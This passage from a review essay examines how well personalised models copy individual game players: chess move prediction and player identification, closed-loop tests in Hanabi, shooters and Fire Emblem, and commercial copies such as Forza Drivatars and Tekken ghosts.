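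The survey is weak evidence that style exists. It recorded respondents' opinions but did not test whether they could recognise a player. The question may also have encouraged agreement, because its introduction included the claim that classical commentators and machine learning studies suggest players have "fingerprints" in their decisions.

### Better population models

How much it helps to know the player depends on how well the population model already predicts moves, and population models have improved a great deal since Transfer Maia. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit and learns how the squares relate to one another as the position changes. Its input is the current position, the seven previous positions, and both players' ratings. Maia-3, the paper's largest model for predicting human moves,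 matched 57.1 per cent of moves on a test set, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original Maia.

That 5.5-point improvement is larger than the average gain from personalising the original Maia, and it required no information about the player except a rating. Some of Transfer Maia's gain may therefore have come from information in the position that a better general model would also have used. The personal networks predicted other people less well than Maia did, so this can't explain the whole gain. Monroe and colleagues don't report personalised models, so we don't know how much a player's identity would add to Maia-3.

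*Matilda*, from July 2026, gives a partial answer. It takes Maia-3's sixteen most probable moves in a position and has Stockfish evaluate them. A small network, which has learned from human games when these evaluations help predict a move, then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. The network can also take a vector of 32 numbers representing the player. Testing it with and without the vector, on positions from the same games, shows how much knowing the player helps.

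Among blitz players rated above 3000, the engine's evaluations raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent, and the player vectors added 0.2 points. Most of the first gain came from the engine, since a version trained on the same data without its evaluations reduced the prediction error by only about half a per cent. The evaluations helped most where Maia-3's top choice lost to a tactic and the player had found the engine's move. Where players departed from the engine's choice, the evaluations made predictions slightly worse. This fits the suggestion that models are hard to personalise to elite players because so many of their moves are the best ones, which a model can predict by calculating better, without any information about the player.

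Knowing who was playing improved predictions more for weaker players. Fitting personal vectors to players rated between 1000 and 2500 reduced the negative log-likelihood by 1.1 per cent on average. The reduction was 0.3 per cent near the top of that range and 1.4 per cent near the bottom. The paper's explanation is that weaker players choose from a wider range of moves. Among players above 2500, personal vectors improved predictions when the player had more than a minute left, but made them slightly worse when the player had under ten seconds, which leaves little opportunity to express a preference.

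Even these small gains may not be entirely personal. In a further test, the author gave players new to the model the average vector of others at a similar rating. This reduced the error by 0.8 per cent without using any of the new players' games. Fitting a vector to a new player's first 500 moves, without starting from that average, reduced it by 0.9 per cent. Much of the apparent benefit of personalisation could therefore be a correction that would suit anyone at that level.

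However, attaching 32 numbers to a frozen network is a very limited form of personalisation. Transfer Maia could change its whole network, so *Matilda* probably understates what a more thorough method could add. A fair test would fine-tune all of Maia-3 on players with thousands of games each and check the result on other people, as McIlroy-Young and colleagues did with the original.

### Is move-matching the right test of style?

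Sogliuzzo and colleagues reject move-matching as the main measure of style and propose comparing the overall distribution of moves. They describe each move by the board before and after it, use two compression methods to reduce that description to a point on a plane, and divide the plane into a 15-by-15 grid. They can then count how often moves by a player and by a copy of that player fall in each cell.

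To compare the two sets of frequencies, P and Q, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½D(P ‖ M) + ½D(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of P and Q. D is the extra log loss from predicting one distribution's moves with the probabilities in M. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The researchers also tested their copies with search added. The search tried out likely continuations, scored the resulting positions with Maia-2's own estimates and played the move it had examined most. Accuracy fell from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent, but divergence also fell, from 0.141 to 0.101, so by the second measure the copies became more like the players.

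The paper warns that smoothing may explain part of the improvement. Without search, a copy always plays its most probable move, so its moves may fall into fewer cells than a person's do. Search could spread them more evenly and so bring the copy closer to almost any human player, without capturing anything specific to this player. The compression and the coarse grid could hide the difference, since quite different moves can land in the same cell.

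Adding search to Maia-2 without any personal tuning would help show how much of the improvement depends on the player. A second test could compare each copy that uses search with all sixteen players, including its own. If search brought the copies closer to everyone by a similar amount, smoothing would be the likely cause.

On average, a searching copy was about as far from its player (0.101) as the two most similar players were from each other (also 0.101). By comparison, two sets of the same player's games diverged by 0.046 on average and never by more than 0.069. The copies' divergence was lowered in part by the test itself, because they chose their moves in positions from the real player's games, so the "before" half of each description already matched.

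Search can improve accuracy, as it did in *Matilda*, where a network trained on human games decided how much weight to give a strong engine's evaluations. It ruined accuracy in the copies of the champions, where the search chose the move itself, without any training on when a person would choose differently.

Comparing distributions of moves also has a weakness, because it ignores the circumstances of each choice. If the gambit player attacks only opponents who panic, a copy that attacks only calm opponents could still match the player's distribution perfectly. Move-matching would detect the difference because it compares choices position by position.

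Move-matching also misses any habit that doesn't change the top choice. If the gambit player makes a sacrifice 40 per cent of the time and other players make it 10 per cent, a perfect personal model and a perfect population model both predict the quiet move, so they get the same accuracy score but different log losses. *Matilda* shows this effect in real games, where the style vectors slightly reduced the negative log-likelihood for players rated above 2500 while accuracy stayed at 62.8 per cent.

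Negative log-likelihood therefore seems the better main measure for predicting individual choices. It keeps each choice in its context and gives credit for capturing a player's habits even when they aren't the most likely move. It can't show whether a copy's games as a whole resemble the player's. A distributional measure could help show this, once researchers have ruled out smoothing.

### How much is a gain of a few points?

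In a game with 35 moves per side after the opening, a 4.5-point gain in accuracy means the model predicts about 1.6 more of a player's moves. If only a quarter of positions leave any room for personal habits, the same gain amounts to 18 points in those positions. None of the studies establishes the true fraction, so a gain in accuracy doesn't directly measure how much of a player's style the model has captured.

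McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that personalising Maia to an individual improves its predictions about as much as Maia improves on traditional engines, which make no attempt to play like people. Those engines still match many human moves, because people and machines often find the same good move.

Transfer Maia's best result still leaves 42 per cent of moves unmatched. Even a perfect copy couldn't be expected to match every move because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player won't always make the same choice in the same position. But not all of the remainder should be put down to chance. The original Maia missed 48 per cent of moves on the test set used for Maia-3, and Maia-3's results show that at least a tenth of those misses were predictable.

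If one of the 400 personal networks correctly predicts a few more moves per game than the others, that is only weak evidence of who played a single game. Over 100 games, those extra predictions add up to a lead large enough to identify the player in nearly every case.

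## Identifying players from their moves

To name the player behind a set of games, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal networks on the games and picked the one that predicted the most moves correctly. A random guess would be right 0.25 per cent of the time. Their success rate depended on how many games they had and how much of each game they used:

| Games available | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
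|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 95% | 55% |

Accuracy is lower in the last column partly because there are fewer moves to judge by, but that can't be the whole reason. If a game lasts about 40 moves a side, 100 games contain about 2,500 of a player's moves after ply 30, while 30 whole games contain only 1,200. Yet accuracy was much higher with the 30 whole games (94 per cent against 55). Early moves are therefore better evidence of a player's identity than later ones.

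The researchers also tried identifying players from their blunders alone, which they defined as moves that cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 per cent. Blunders made up about 35 per cent of all moves and identified the player 98.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than all the moves together. Among 400 players, the difference is two or three people, so it doesn't show that excluding the good moves helps. But about a third of the moves identified players as accurately as all of them, which suggests that a typical blunder is more distinctive than a typical good move. Some of these blunders may be deliberate. A player's favourite gambit, for example, would count as one if the engine rated it poorly enough.

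### How a small edge adds up

Suppose the right network predicts 55 per cent of a player's moves and each wrong network predicts 50 per cent. In a game of 35 moves, the right network predicts about 19 correctly on average and a wrong one 17 or 18, so luck can easily reverse the order. Over 100 such games, the averages are 1,925 and 1,750. The lead is 100 times larger, but random variation is only 10 times larger because it grows with the square root of the number of moves. The lead is then about four times the typical random variation in the gap between two networks. If the moves are independent, the chance that any of the 399 wrong networks catches up is below 1 per cent.

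McIlroy-Young and colleagues turn this reasoning into a guarantee with a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events is likely to stray from its average. They draw a line halfway between the two expected scores. The method can fail only if the right network ends up on or below the line or a wrong one reaches it. With n candidates and m moves, the total chance of this is less than

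n · e^(−ε²m/24),

where ε is the right network's proportional advantage. That chance stays below a chosen risk δ if

m > (24/ε²)(ln n + ln(1/δ)).

For 400 candidates, an advantage of a tenth (55 per cent instead of 50) and a 10 per cent risk of error, 2,400 × (5.99 + 2.30) ≈ 19,900 moves suffice. The paper has ln(100) where it should have ln(10). Using ln(100) would give about 25,400 moves, which contradicts the paper's own figure of under 20,000.

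The bound is very cautious, since it requires 500 games or more when 100 are enough in practice. It is more useful for showing what makes identification hard. The number of moves needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 400 candidates to 47,864 raises it by less than 60 per cent, to about 31,400. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of moves needed. In practice, the advantage and the number of candidates are connected, because a larger pool is more likely to include someone who plays almost the same way. Real moves aren't independent either, since a network that misjudges a position may miss several moves in a row.

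### Comparing players as vectors

Running every candidate's network on every set of games becomes impractical with thousands of candidates. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, by mostly the same team, instead trains a single network to summarise games as vectors of 512 numbers, so that games by the same person have similar vectors. The researchers adapted the method from speaker verification, which checks whether a recording is of a particular person's voice.

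The network encodes each of the player's moves from the boards before and after it. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then combines the moves of a game into one vector. The average of a player's game vectors is the player's vector. Each training step used 20 games from each of 40 players. It adjusted the network to bring each game's vector closer to the average of the same player's other games and further from the averages of the other 39 players. The training data came from 63.7 million blitz games by 16,181 Lichess players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000.

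To identify someone, the researchers computed a vector from 100 of that person's games. They then chose the candidate whose vector, computed from a separate 100 games, pointed in the most similar direction. They compared this with a simple baseline that only records a player's first five moves in the part of each game that the test uses. The players to identify in this table were all absent from training, except in the third row, which mixes new and familiar players:

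| Players to identify | Candidates | Part of the game | Baseline | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | whole game | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| 578 amateurs | 2,844 | from move 15 | 24.4% | 86.0% |
| 41,184 amateurs | 41,184 | from move 15 | 8.5% | 54.0% |
| 408 high-ranked players | 2,157 | whole game | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| 408 high-ranked players | 2,157 | from move 15 | 3.9% | 30.8% |

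The first row is less impressive than it looks, because five opening moves per game were enough to identify the right amateur 93 per cent of the time. The second row is better evidence that the network recognised more than memorised openings. It identified amateurs from its training data about as accurately (85.3 per cent), so it had learned a general way of telling players apart. Accuracy began to level off at around 50 games per player.

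The third row adds people with as few as 1,000 recorded games. *Mixture of Masters* attributes the drop to these players' less settled habits, though the larger pool must also contain more players who play almost alike.

The researchers also tested the network on the 400 players who had personal networks. From move 15 on, it identified 95.3 per cent of them, while the personal networks identified 55.2 per cent. The low figures in the last column of the first table therefore reflect a weakness of using personal networks to identify players more than a lack of information about the player in later moves.

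Omi and colleagues also compare vectors, but they use the style vectors that control a model's moves. They fit a new style vector to the unidentified games and find the closest one on file. With 100 whole games per player, this correctly identified 94.4 per cent of 10,000 chess players from a pool of 47,864. For players new to the model, it was right 87.6 per cent of the time among 10,000 candidates, even though this version of the model had learned its shared adapters from only 400 people.

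In Rocket League, the same method identified 86.7 per cent of 1,000 players from a pool of 2,000. Some of that accuracy may come from equipment, since a keyboard and a gamepad could produce different patterns of input.

These methods could also link an anonymous account to its owner's main one. The paper on the 512-number vectors warns of this risk, and its trained model has not been made public.

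### What gives players away

Leaving out the first 15 moves doesn't remove the influence of the opening, because the opening affects the position long afterwards. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, vectors computed only from later moves still group high-ranked players by their usual first move as White. The researchers also split individual players' games as White by whether the player first advanced the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, a player's two sets of games were as far apart as the games of different people.

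They then trained a second network only on moves from move 15 onwards. It identified 39 per cent of 232 players, while the main network identified 99 per cent in the same test. The researchers think the main network uses what it learned about openings even when it receives only later moves. It may infer the opening from the middlegame. The second network also had less of each game to learn from, which could explain some of the gap.

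The personal networks may have a related advantage. A network trained on thousands of King's Gambits should predict anybody's moves in King's Gambit positions better than one trained on few of them. Its success in the identification test could therefore come partly from its training on that type of position, and only partly from what it has learned about the player. This could be checked by comparing only players who share a repertoire, or by learning a player's vector from king's-pawn games and trying to recognise the player in queen's-pawn games. The existing vectors would probably do badly on the second test, because those two halves are so far apart.

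Rating explains much less of the network's accuracy than the opening does. When the researchers restricted the pools to players within 100 rating points of each other, the network was still right 92.5 to 100 per cent of the time from move 15 on. The largest of these pools had 522 players, so random guessing would have been right 0.2 per cent of the time. Omi and colleagues don't run this check, and their style vectors partly encode strength, so rating may have contributed more to their results.

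McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tried a classifier that received only the size of the player's error on each move. Its accuracy peaked at 1.4 per cent, but it seems to have classified one game at a time, so comparing it with results based on 100 games is unfair. Turk and Polson (2026) argue in *Chess Signatures of Play* that the order of good and bad moves contains information that is lost in averages. They describe each game as a path that tracks how complicated the position is, how good the moves are and how often they match an engine's choice.

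They prove that, under certain conditions, players whose games produce different distributions of these paths can in principle be told apart, and that the error in a player's estimated profile shrinks with the square root of the number of games. But their experiments use simulated players, and the paths don't record the moves, so two people with the same pattern of accuracy but completely different openings could look identical.

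The timing of the games also complicates identification. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* splits each player's games at random, so the known and unidentified games can come from the same week, or even from a series of rematches against one opponent. If a player changed openings halfway through the period, both sets would contain the same mix of old and new openings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also set aside later games, which are a better test, and report qualitatively the same results on them. This rules out a signal that lasts only a few weeks, but not slower change over a career.

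Nobody has tested time control in the same way. The amateur studies use only blitz games, so a general difference between fast and slow chess can't have helped identify players, though a player's preference for three-minute over five-minute games might have. It is unknown whether a vector learned from someone's blitz games would identify the same person in a slow tournament game.

### Identifying the strongest players

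The network's poor results with high-ranked players are hard to interpret. It was trained only on amateurs' games, while the high-ranked players' games came from two websites and included all time controls. On whole games it did worse than the baseline, so it failed to use information in the first five moves. A version trained only on high-ranked players did much worse still, perhaps because there were only 1,813 of them.

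Identification is easier in a small group with a separate model for each player. *Mixture of Masters* scored ten grandmasters' held-out games with all ten personal models, and the right model gave the moves the highest probability in nine of the ten cases. A second network, which turns pictures of the board into vectors, was less successful, placing the true player among its three closest matches 68 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent by chance.

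Hanna tested whether models of eight elite players each predicted their own player's moves in games against outsiders better than the other models did, before the models played one another. The right model came first for all eight players under both methods of personalisation. But with the first method, its negative log-likelihood was only 0.0044 lower per move than the average for the wrong models, which means it gave the player's moves about 0.4 per cent more probability. Over roughly 5,900 positions per player, that difference compounds to odds of more than 100 billion to one in favour of the right model over a typical wrong one, if the moves are treated as independent.

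### Naming a player without playing like one

A perfect identification score therefore doesn't require a good copy of the player. The grandmaster models in *Mixture of Masters* matched only 45 to 50 per cent of their players' moves. Omi and colleagues' chess model mispredicts 41 per cent of moves, yet it identifies the right player from almost 48,000 more than 90 per cent of the time. The network in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* identifies players but can't choose moves.

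Identification shows that people leave a stable personal signal in their moves, but not what the signal consists of or whether it is what a chess player would call style. When *Mixture of Masters* asked survey respondents to label the ten grandmasters as attacking, positional, defensive or creative, they largely agreed on only four. The signal also doesn't have to reflect what players want, since their blunders identify them just as well.

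The test is also relative, because the right model only has to match the player's moves better than the other models do, so a poor copy can pass. Failing is still a bad sign for a copy, because a perfect copy of a distinctive player would pass with enough games.

Suppose the gambit player offers a certain sacrifice 40 per cent of the time. Because of shrinkage, the player's personal model offers it only 20 per cent of the time, and everyone else's models offer it 5 per cent of the time. After the position has come up 20 times, the evidence will typically favour the player's own model by about 8,000 to one. More games would make the identification more certain, but the model would still offer the sacrifice half as often as the player does.

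## Tests in which the copy plays the game

In a closed-loop test, the copy plays whole games. This is harder than predicting the next move, because the copy must continue from positions its own moves created, where its errors can compound. Whole games also make it easy to see when the copy plays a sacrifice half as often as the person it imitates.

A clone can fail such a test completely. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints from their partners. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes a clone trained on 1,700 human games that scored zero in every game it played with itself. A clone of a Hanabi program's play scored zero in 97 per cent of its games, so the quirks of human players can't be the main cause. The researchers then paired the clone of human play with the program. Like people, the clone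 sometimes played a card it had received no hint about, but it hadn't learned when people do this. When it made such a play with its newest card, the play failed 95.5 per cent of the time, far more often than chance would predict.

Good predictions don't guarantee competent play either. In *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Hamelink (2025) trained one agent only on recordings of fighting-game matches in which both players used the character Fox, and another to play Fox from recordings of matches against other characters. On recordings of Fox against Fox, the second agent predicted the players' inputs almost as well as the first. But when each agent played 100 Fox-against-Fox matches against the game's strongest built-in opponent, the first won 81 and the second won 7.

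Hamelink pooled recordings from many ranked players, so these agents differ in the match-ups they learned from, not in the person they copied. A faithful copy of a weak player should also lose about as often as that player does, so winning is the wrong target for a personal copy. A test of likeness has to compare the copy's games with the person's own.

### Models of elite players against each other

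Hanna made this comparison for eight of the world's best chess players: Carlsen, Nakamura, Nepomniachtchi, So, Caruana, Vachier-Lagrave, Aronian and Firouzja. They had played 1,609 recorded games against one another, between 25 and 131 for each of the 28 pairs. Hanna withheld these games and trained the personal models only on games against other opponents. The models then played one another, and Hanna compared their games with the withheld ones.

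The generic model in this study was trained first on Lichess games and then on broadcasts of professional games, so it already models elite play. Its training data excluded every game involving any of the eight players. If a personal model does better, it isn't because the generic model lacked training on strong players' games.

Hanna personalised the generic model in two ways. The player-vector method replaces the numbers that tell the network the mover's rating with 128 numbers learned from that player's games. Each player has a separate training run. The re-ranking method takes the generic model's five most probable moves and adjusts their scores:

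new score = old score + σ√32 · cos(move, player).

Here 32 numbers describe each move and another 32 describe the player. The cosine is high when the two vectors point in the same direction, and σ sets the strength of the adjustment. A move therefore becomes more probable if it resembles the moves this player tends to choose.

The re-ranking method trains its models of all eight players together, with a shared network that describes the moves, so the models are not fully independent. However, none of them learned from a game between two of the eight. Joint training may also have helped the network find the features that best separate these particular players.

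For each pair, the models played 10,000 games, half with each colour. Hanna measured the difference between the models' games and the real ones by total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of the two sets of games that fall into category x. Suppose the real games split into 30 per cent wins, 50 per cent draws and 20 per cent losses, while the models produce 20, 65 and 15. The distance is ½(0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15, which means that 15 per cent of the games would have to change category to make the two sets match. For openings, the categories are families such as the Sicilian Defence.

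| Method | Compared | Both models generic | Both models personal | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player vector | Results | 0.164 | 0.150 | 22 of 28 |
| Player vector | Openings | 0.554 | 0.537 | 22 of 28 |
| Re-ranking | Results | 0.163 | 0.163 | 13 of 28 |
| Re-ranking | Openings | 0.555 | 0.437 | 27 of 28 |

The player vector mainly improved the results, and re-ranking improved only the openings. After seeing this, Hanna combined the two without further training and got most of both gains (0.152 for results and 0.444 for openings). This suggests that the two improvements don't conflict, but the combination needs a fresh test because it wasn't planned in advance.

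The gain in results may have more to do with strength than with style. The player vector replaces the rating, so training can correct the network's estimate of a player's strength. Re-ranking doesn't change the rating input, and it didn't improve the results.

Hanna checked whether the improvements depended on matching each model to the right player by assigning the eight models to the eight names in all 8! = 40,320 possible ways. With re-ranking, the correct assignment matched the real openings better than all 40,319 others. The average over all assignments was 0.580, worse than the generic models' 0.555, so on average a generic model matched a player's openings better than another player's model did. With the player vector, the correct assignment ranked 143rd for results and 1,789th for openings.

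Many of the assignments are nearly the same, so beating 40,319 rivals is less decisive than it sounds. An assignment that swaps only two players leaves 15 of the 28 pairs unchanged. Hanna also replaced one player in a pair at a time. Judged by openings, the correct re-ranking model beat about 90 per cent of these substitutes, and the correct player vector beat 63 per cent.

The small number of real games inflates all the distances. Even a perfect model of a pair would differ by chance from a sample of 25 games. Hanna estimated this effect by drawing equally small samples from the models' own games and measuring their distance from the full set. For openings under re-ranking, sampling alone produced a distance of 0.381 with generic models and 0.319 with personal ones. The personal models' openings seem easier to estimate from a few games, probably because they vary less.

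About half of the improvement in openings therefore coincides with a drop in sampling error. These distances can't simply be subtracted, but as a rough guide, the part above sampling error fell from 0.17 to 0.12 for openings and from 0.06 to 0.04 for results under the player vector. Hanna gives no confidence interval for the averages over all pairs.

Sampling error is less likely to explain why the correct assignment succeeded. Renaming the models only reshuffles the same 28 sets of games, so it can't change how varied their openings are overall.

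The models also chose their moves through Hanna's engine filter, which suppresses deliberate gambits. Hanna picked the mildest setting tested that kept the models at a human-like strength on held-out games, but it still made the eight players' models less distinct from one another on those games. The generic models used the same filter, so it doesn't bias the comparison in the table, but the copies might have been more individual without it.

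Openings are also only part of a player's style. A model could reproduce someone's repertoire and then play the middlegame like any other grandmaster. Two thirds of the training positions came from middlegames and endgames, but the evaluation covers those phases only through the final result. Those results aren't fully comparable with the results of real games, because the models can't resign or agree to a draw. Some of the remaining gap may also arise because elite players prepare for particular opponents, and Hanna's test can't separate that effect from ordinary faults in the models.

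### Copies in shooting games

In a shooting game, a copy has to act many times a second. In *Humanlike Behavior in a Third-Person Shooter with Imitation Learning*, Farhang, Mulcahy and colleagues built an arena in Fortnite and recorded a total of eight hours of five people fighting a computer-controlled opponent. They trained a transformer on the recordings, with an extra input that identifies the player, so that changing this input should change the style of play.

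One test of individual style used four players and two habits, jumping and crouching. Some of the players jumped or crouched often, and others never did. When the model played, it reproduced these differences, but it jumped and crouched less often than the real players and did not reproduce Player 3's crouching at all.

One possible cause, which the researchers didn't test, is the way the model turns predictions into actions. It treats every action as a number and learns by minimising squared error. Suppose a player crouches in 30 per cent of the moments that look the same to the model. If the model predicts q, its average squared error is

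0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q²,

which is lowest when q is 0.3. But the game needs a yes or a no, so the program compares the prediction with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the copy never crouches in those moments. Much the same happens to a chess copy that always plays its most probable move.

Crouching at random with probability 0.3 would restore the right overall rate. But at 30 frames a second, a fresh draw for every frame would make the character bob up and down, so the model would also have to set how long each crouch lasts. Shrinkage towards the other players could also explain the low rates, because there was so little data. Farhang and colleagues found that copying individuals made the model less skilful for some identities, and they suggest that larger datasets might help.

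Shooting was a separate problem. Players tended to hold the trigger down, so the recordings contained few examples of someone starting to fire. The model learned to fire mainly when it had already fired within the last 60 frames, or about two seconds. The researchers added a hand-written rule that starts firing when the aim is roughly on target, so this part of the copy's play didn't come from the player. They also found that a model's score on held-out recordings was only weakly related to how well it did in the game.

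In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom* (2024), Spick, Bradley and colleagues trained a separate agent to imitate each of three people who played Doom 2 against other people. Each copy then played against the game's standard bots for an hour, and the researchers compared maps of where the copies and the players had spent their time. One player, whom the paper calls LeanCeiling, mostly avoided the dangerous centre of the arena, and so did the copy. Another, PointlessSolitaire, tended to rush to the centre, and that player's copy spent more time there.

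The scores partly fit these descriptions. LeanCeiling died least often of the three players, as did LeanCeiling's copy among the copies. PointlessSolitaire made the most kills of the players, and PointlessSolitaire's copy did the most damage of the copies. But that copy made about as many kills as the third player's copy (9.2 against 9.3), although PointlessSolitaire had made many more than the third player (20.1 against 15.8). The players faced people and the copies faced bots, so only the order of the scores is worth comparing.

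The copies sometimes got stuck against walls, a situation missing from the recordings, and this left bright patches on their maps that look like favourite places. Spick and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They did measure camera movement, and the imitation agents were much closer to people (a distance of 0.02) than agents trained by trial and error to win (0.14). This is evidence that the imitation agents move like people, but not that LeanCeiling's copy moves more like LeanCeiling than like PointlessSolitaire. Comparing every copy's map with every player's, using the same kind of distance, would have tested this.

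### Designed characters and trained clones

A copy also needs to beat the simpler approach of guessing what sort of player someone is. Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Personas versus Clones for Player Decision Modeling*, using MiniDungeons, a small maze game with monsters, potions and treasure. They recorded 38 people playing ten levels. Their five "personas" are agents that pursue goals chosen by a designer, such as killing monsters, avoiding risk or collecting treasure. They trained each clone to choose the same actions as one player on nine levels, then tested it on the tenth.

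The researchers measured action agreement and tactical agreement. For action agreement, they put the agent into each situation from the player's recording and checked whether it took the same next step as the player. For tactical agreement, they let the agent act until it reached a monster, a potion, a treasure or the exit, checked whether the player had gone to the same kind of thing next, and then returned the agent to the player's path. The tactical measure is a closed-loop test for only a few steps at a time, so errors have little chance to build up.

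| Agent | Action agreement | Tactical agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Designed personas | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Clones | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Agents trained on the test level | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The clones did only slightly better than the personas, possibly because the players were so alike. The treasure collector was the best-matching persona for 326 of the 380 recordings when matched by action and for 329 when matched by tactics. Most of these people may have wanted treasure, which does nothing in MiniDungeons except raise a counter, or they may just have been in the habit of picking it up.

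The agents in the last row learned from the same recording that the researchers tested them on, so they show how closely this simple kind of agent can follow a player's steps. Surprisingly, they matched more steps than the clones did but fewer of the player's next targets. Many steps in a maze just continue along a corridor, so an agent can get most of them right and still take the wrong turning.

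### Do players recognise themselves?

Statistics can miss something obvious to the person being copied, so some researchers have asked the players themselves. Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025), in *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, built a simplified version of a turn-based strategy game in which two teams of four units fight on a small grid. Twelve people who knew such games each played five rounds against a rule-based enemy. The researchers trained copies of six of them, who later faced their own copies. Each of the other six faced a copy of someone else.

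Training combined behavioural cloning with a method that rewards an agent when a second network can't tell its actions from the player's. The copies also got rewards for defeating enemies and winning, so they weren't pure imitations, and some of what they learned may have come from the game instead of the person.

Three of the six copies moved about as much as their players, two moved less, and one moved considerably more. All six copies rarely attacked and were poor at reproducing their players' more effective attacks. Smid and colleagues conclude that the copies imitate defence better than offence.

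Several players who faced their own copies recognised parts of their own play. One wrote that the enemy stayed back "as I did". Another noticed that the copy left its magic unit exposed, "which is a habit I have". A third said that it mirrored their strategy by escaping instead of attacking.

The control group makes these comments less convincing. Five of its six members also described an enemy that retreated or played more defensively, although their enemy was a copy of someone else. One of them wrote that the enemy used the same strategy they had used in their own first five rounds, but less cleverly.

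All the players may have retreated often, because the rule-based enemy was hard to beat and often forced them back. The software could also have made any copy look cautious. To attack, a copy had to choose a target and a square to attack from, and if that attack was impossible, the program could replace it with a move or make the unit wait.

The remark about the exposed magic unit is better evidence because it describes a more specific habit, but it is only one remark by one player. The mirrored team, with the same units in the same starting positions, may also have encouraged people to see themselves in it. A stronger test would have each player face several unlabelled copies and try to pick out their own.

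Satisfaction ratings also did not differ detectably between people who faced their own copy and people who faced someone else's (p = 0.92). With only six people in each group, though, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

Liu (2017), in *Creating Human-like Fighting Game AI through Planning*, describes an older experiment that did not ask players for their opinions. Researchers made "ghosts" for Street Fighter that use a player's actions at the frequencies recorded in different situations. Players watched recordings of themselves and of their ghosts, and pressed the buttons they would have pressed at each moment. The researchers compared these inputs with the actions in the recordings. The similarity for the ghosts' recordings was about 75 per cent of that for the players' own.

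This design is clever because it allows for the fact that people don't press exactly the same buttons every time. The player's agreement with their own recording is therefore a fairer standard than perfect agreement. The design also collects the player's choices in situations that the copy reached, much as DAgger does. A third set of recordings, from a different player, would show how much of the 75 per cent any competent player would achieve.

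Liu points out that such a ghost ignores the opponent's state, including how they are blocking, and doesn't capture variations in timing. A player might use a low attack several times to get the opponent used to blocking low, and then jump in with an attack from the air. A ghost could use both attacks as often as the player does without ever setting up this trick.

Outside observers may be poor judges of individual style. *Identification of Play Styles in Universal Fighting Engine* (2021) describes a similarity measure that could match fighting-game players to their own behaviour profiles, even when they faced different opponents. But people struggled to compare styles across many video clips, and even dedicated players had trouble telling computer-controlled characters from human ones.

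A bot that passes for human may not pass for a particular person. Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, asked people to judge videos of bots in a team shooting game and concluded that their bots were human-like. A bot could pass that test by playing like an average of many people, with no individual style.

### Copies in commercial games

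Game companies have offered copies of their customers for about two decades. The best known may be the Drivatars of the Forza racing series, which take a player's place in other people's races. Microsoft's own account, Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*, traces them to the company's research laboratory in Cambridge, England. Liu writes that the first version learned how a player drove on different kinds of track segment and repeated that behaviour whenever those segments came up. The designers therefore had to build their tracks from a fixed set of segments.

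Starting with Forza Motorsport 5, the Drivatar system ran on Microsoft's servers and learned from the whole population as well as the individual. A developer told Kill Screen that the game uploaded each driver's racing line, the positions of the other cars and what the driver did in response. In an interview reported by Operation Sports, the game's director, Dan Greenawalt, said the system doesn't need to understand a manoeuvre, only to detect that, say, 300,000 people out of a million do it. A friend's Drivatar might therefore use tricks learned from strangers, which makes it closer to a population model with personal adjustments than to a clone.

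Xbox Wire says that in Forza Horizon 2, where players can leave the road, the emphasis moved from precision to aggression and willingness to take shortcuts. The Drivatars also began to find their own shortcuts, which Xbox Wire presents as an unexpected benefit. This may have made the races better, but taking a shortcut that the player never took is a fault in a copy.

Xbox Wire offers no measurement of likeness. It says the effect "may be hard to quantify" and invites readers to try the demo. The academic studies of copied drivers that Liu reviews give some reason for caution. In one, the copy of a careful driver behaved quite differently from the copy of a reckless one, but neither drove in a believably human way. A later study found a trade-off between driving well and driving like the player, and a company that needs entertaining opponents has a reason to favour driving well.

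Forza seems to have since stopped copying players. According to Game Industry Library, the Drivatars in Forza Motorsport (2023) learn to drive by trial and error, without data from players.

The fighting game Killer Instinct has "shadows" that sound more like copies of individual players. In GamesRadar+'s *Thought Shao Kahn was tough?*, the engineer Bruce Hayles says, "Everything your shadow does in a fight is something you've actually done before." A player who never blocks in training gets a shadow that never blocks. Each player has a separate shadow for every character they use. The system also records data separately for each opposing character, so a shadow can fight a slow opponent differently from a fast one.

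If Hayles is right, a shadow can't do anything foreign to its player. It could still do familiar things at the wrong time, as the Hanabi clone did. The design director, James Goddard, guarantees that when players fight their own shadows, the two will at some point make the same move at the same moment. This may feel uncanny, but two strangers using the same character would probably do it eventually too. It would be more useful to compare how often players match their own shadows with how often they match other people's.

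Bandai Namco's *TEKKEN 8* makes similar promises for the game's ghosts, saying that they mimic a player's behaviour and quirks as well as their fighting style, and become more accurate the more the person plays. Dot Esports reports that, according to the developers, a ghost learns in real time and picks up even the combinations of attacks that a player regularly fails to complete. That last claim would be fairly easy to check by comparing how often the player and the ghost fail at each combination.

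In Siliconera's *Tekken 8 Ghost AI*, the reviewer saw their own stubborn unwillingness to block in their ghost. The observation could be accurate, but it has the same weakness as the comments about Mirror Mode. Plenty of players block too little, so the reviewer might have recognised the habit in a stranger's ghost.

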